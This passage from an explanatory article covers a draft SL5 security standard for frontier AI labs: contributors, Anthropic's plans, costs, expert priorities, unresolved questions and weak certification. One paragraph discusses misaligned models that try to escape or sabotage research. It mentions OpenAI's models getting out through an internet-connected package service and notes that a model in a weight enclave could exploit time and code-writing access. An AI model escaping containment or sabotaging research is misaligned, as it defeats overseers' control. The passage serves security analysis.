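Senior people from several labs helped with the draft, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Fluidstack's security chief, Jason Kichen, also took part, which is encouraging because Fluidstack develops sites for Anthropic. The published list of contributors, which was still incomplete, included nobody working for Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle. Being listed doesn't mean that a person endorses the draft or that their employer will follow it.

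Anthropic has published the most about its plans, though its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* doesn't mention SL5 and describes its goals as subject to change. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had prototyped its main research workflows under extreme security, including work without any outside connection, to measure the loss of productivity. It had put little effort into physical security to match. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", and has added goals for the physical security of data centres as its own sites expand.

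This is progress for five months, but a prototype that tests productivity is far from a building that can keep out a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's formal policy is also less ambitious than its research, since it only recommends SL4 to the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company feared falling behind less careful competitors if it acted alone. Anthropic also dropped an earlier promise to pause if it couldn't put required protections in place in time. If Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally, it is unlikely to promise SL5, which would cost much more.

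SL5 protection may also arrive too late. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for that situation, but they hope only to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. A lab whose models reached that point in 2027 would have to slow down, restrict the model severely or run it with weaker protection than the draft calls for.

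Money is part of the reason for the delay. A lab pays the full cost of its security but bears only part of the harm if a hostile state steals its model, so IAPS expects private companies to spend too little. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's original report, proposed a national programme to reach that level. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by more than 20 experts, who also placed joint public and private investment among the ten most important steps. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from attempting theft or sabotage first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Their first choice suggests that they don't expect defences alone to be enough. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could gain from several of the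 recommendations.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in this first version that they don't know whether suitable chips will be ready in time, how low the egress limit should be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Privacy law is another difficulty, because California and Illinois restrict how closely employers can monitor their staff, and many leading labs are in California. The draft also needs a fair way to vet employees from other countries, who may be hard to check and to replace.

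The draft has no measures designed for a misaligned model, one that tries to escape or to sabotage research. It treats such a model as a kind of insider and expects defences against states to work against it too. Many of those defences should work. For example, the internet-connected package service that let OpenAI's models out in July could not exist on the SL5 network. But a model inside a weight enclave would have far more time there than any human spy, and would help write the code that people must approve.

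It is also unclear who would check that a site meets the standard. The draft has the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certify it, but leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. An outside inspector would matter even more at a rented site, where the lab can't see everything the host does. In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health industries, RAND found that effective security rules need someone to verify compliance and some way to enforce it, and self-certification provides neither.

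The US government can't yet fill this gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the country's security standards, published its first draft on AI data centres in July 2026. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these data centres with scientific supercomputers and makes basic recommendations for the computing equipment, but leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a later project. These parts of SL5 take the longest to prepare, and labs are signing 20-year leases before any official standard covers them.
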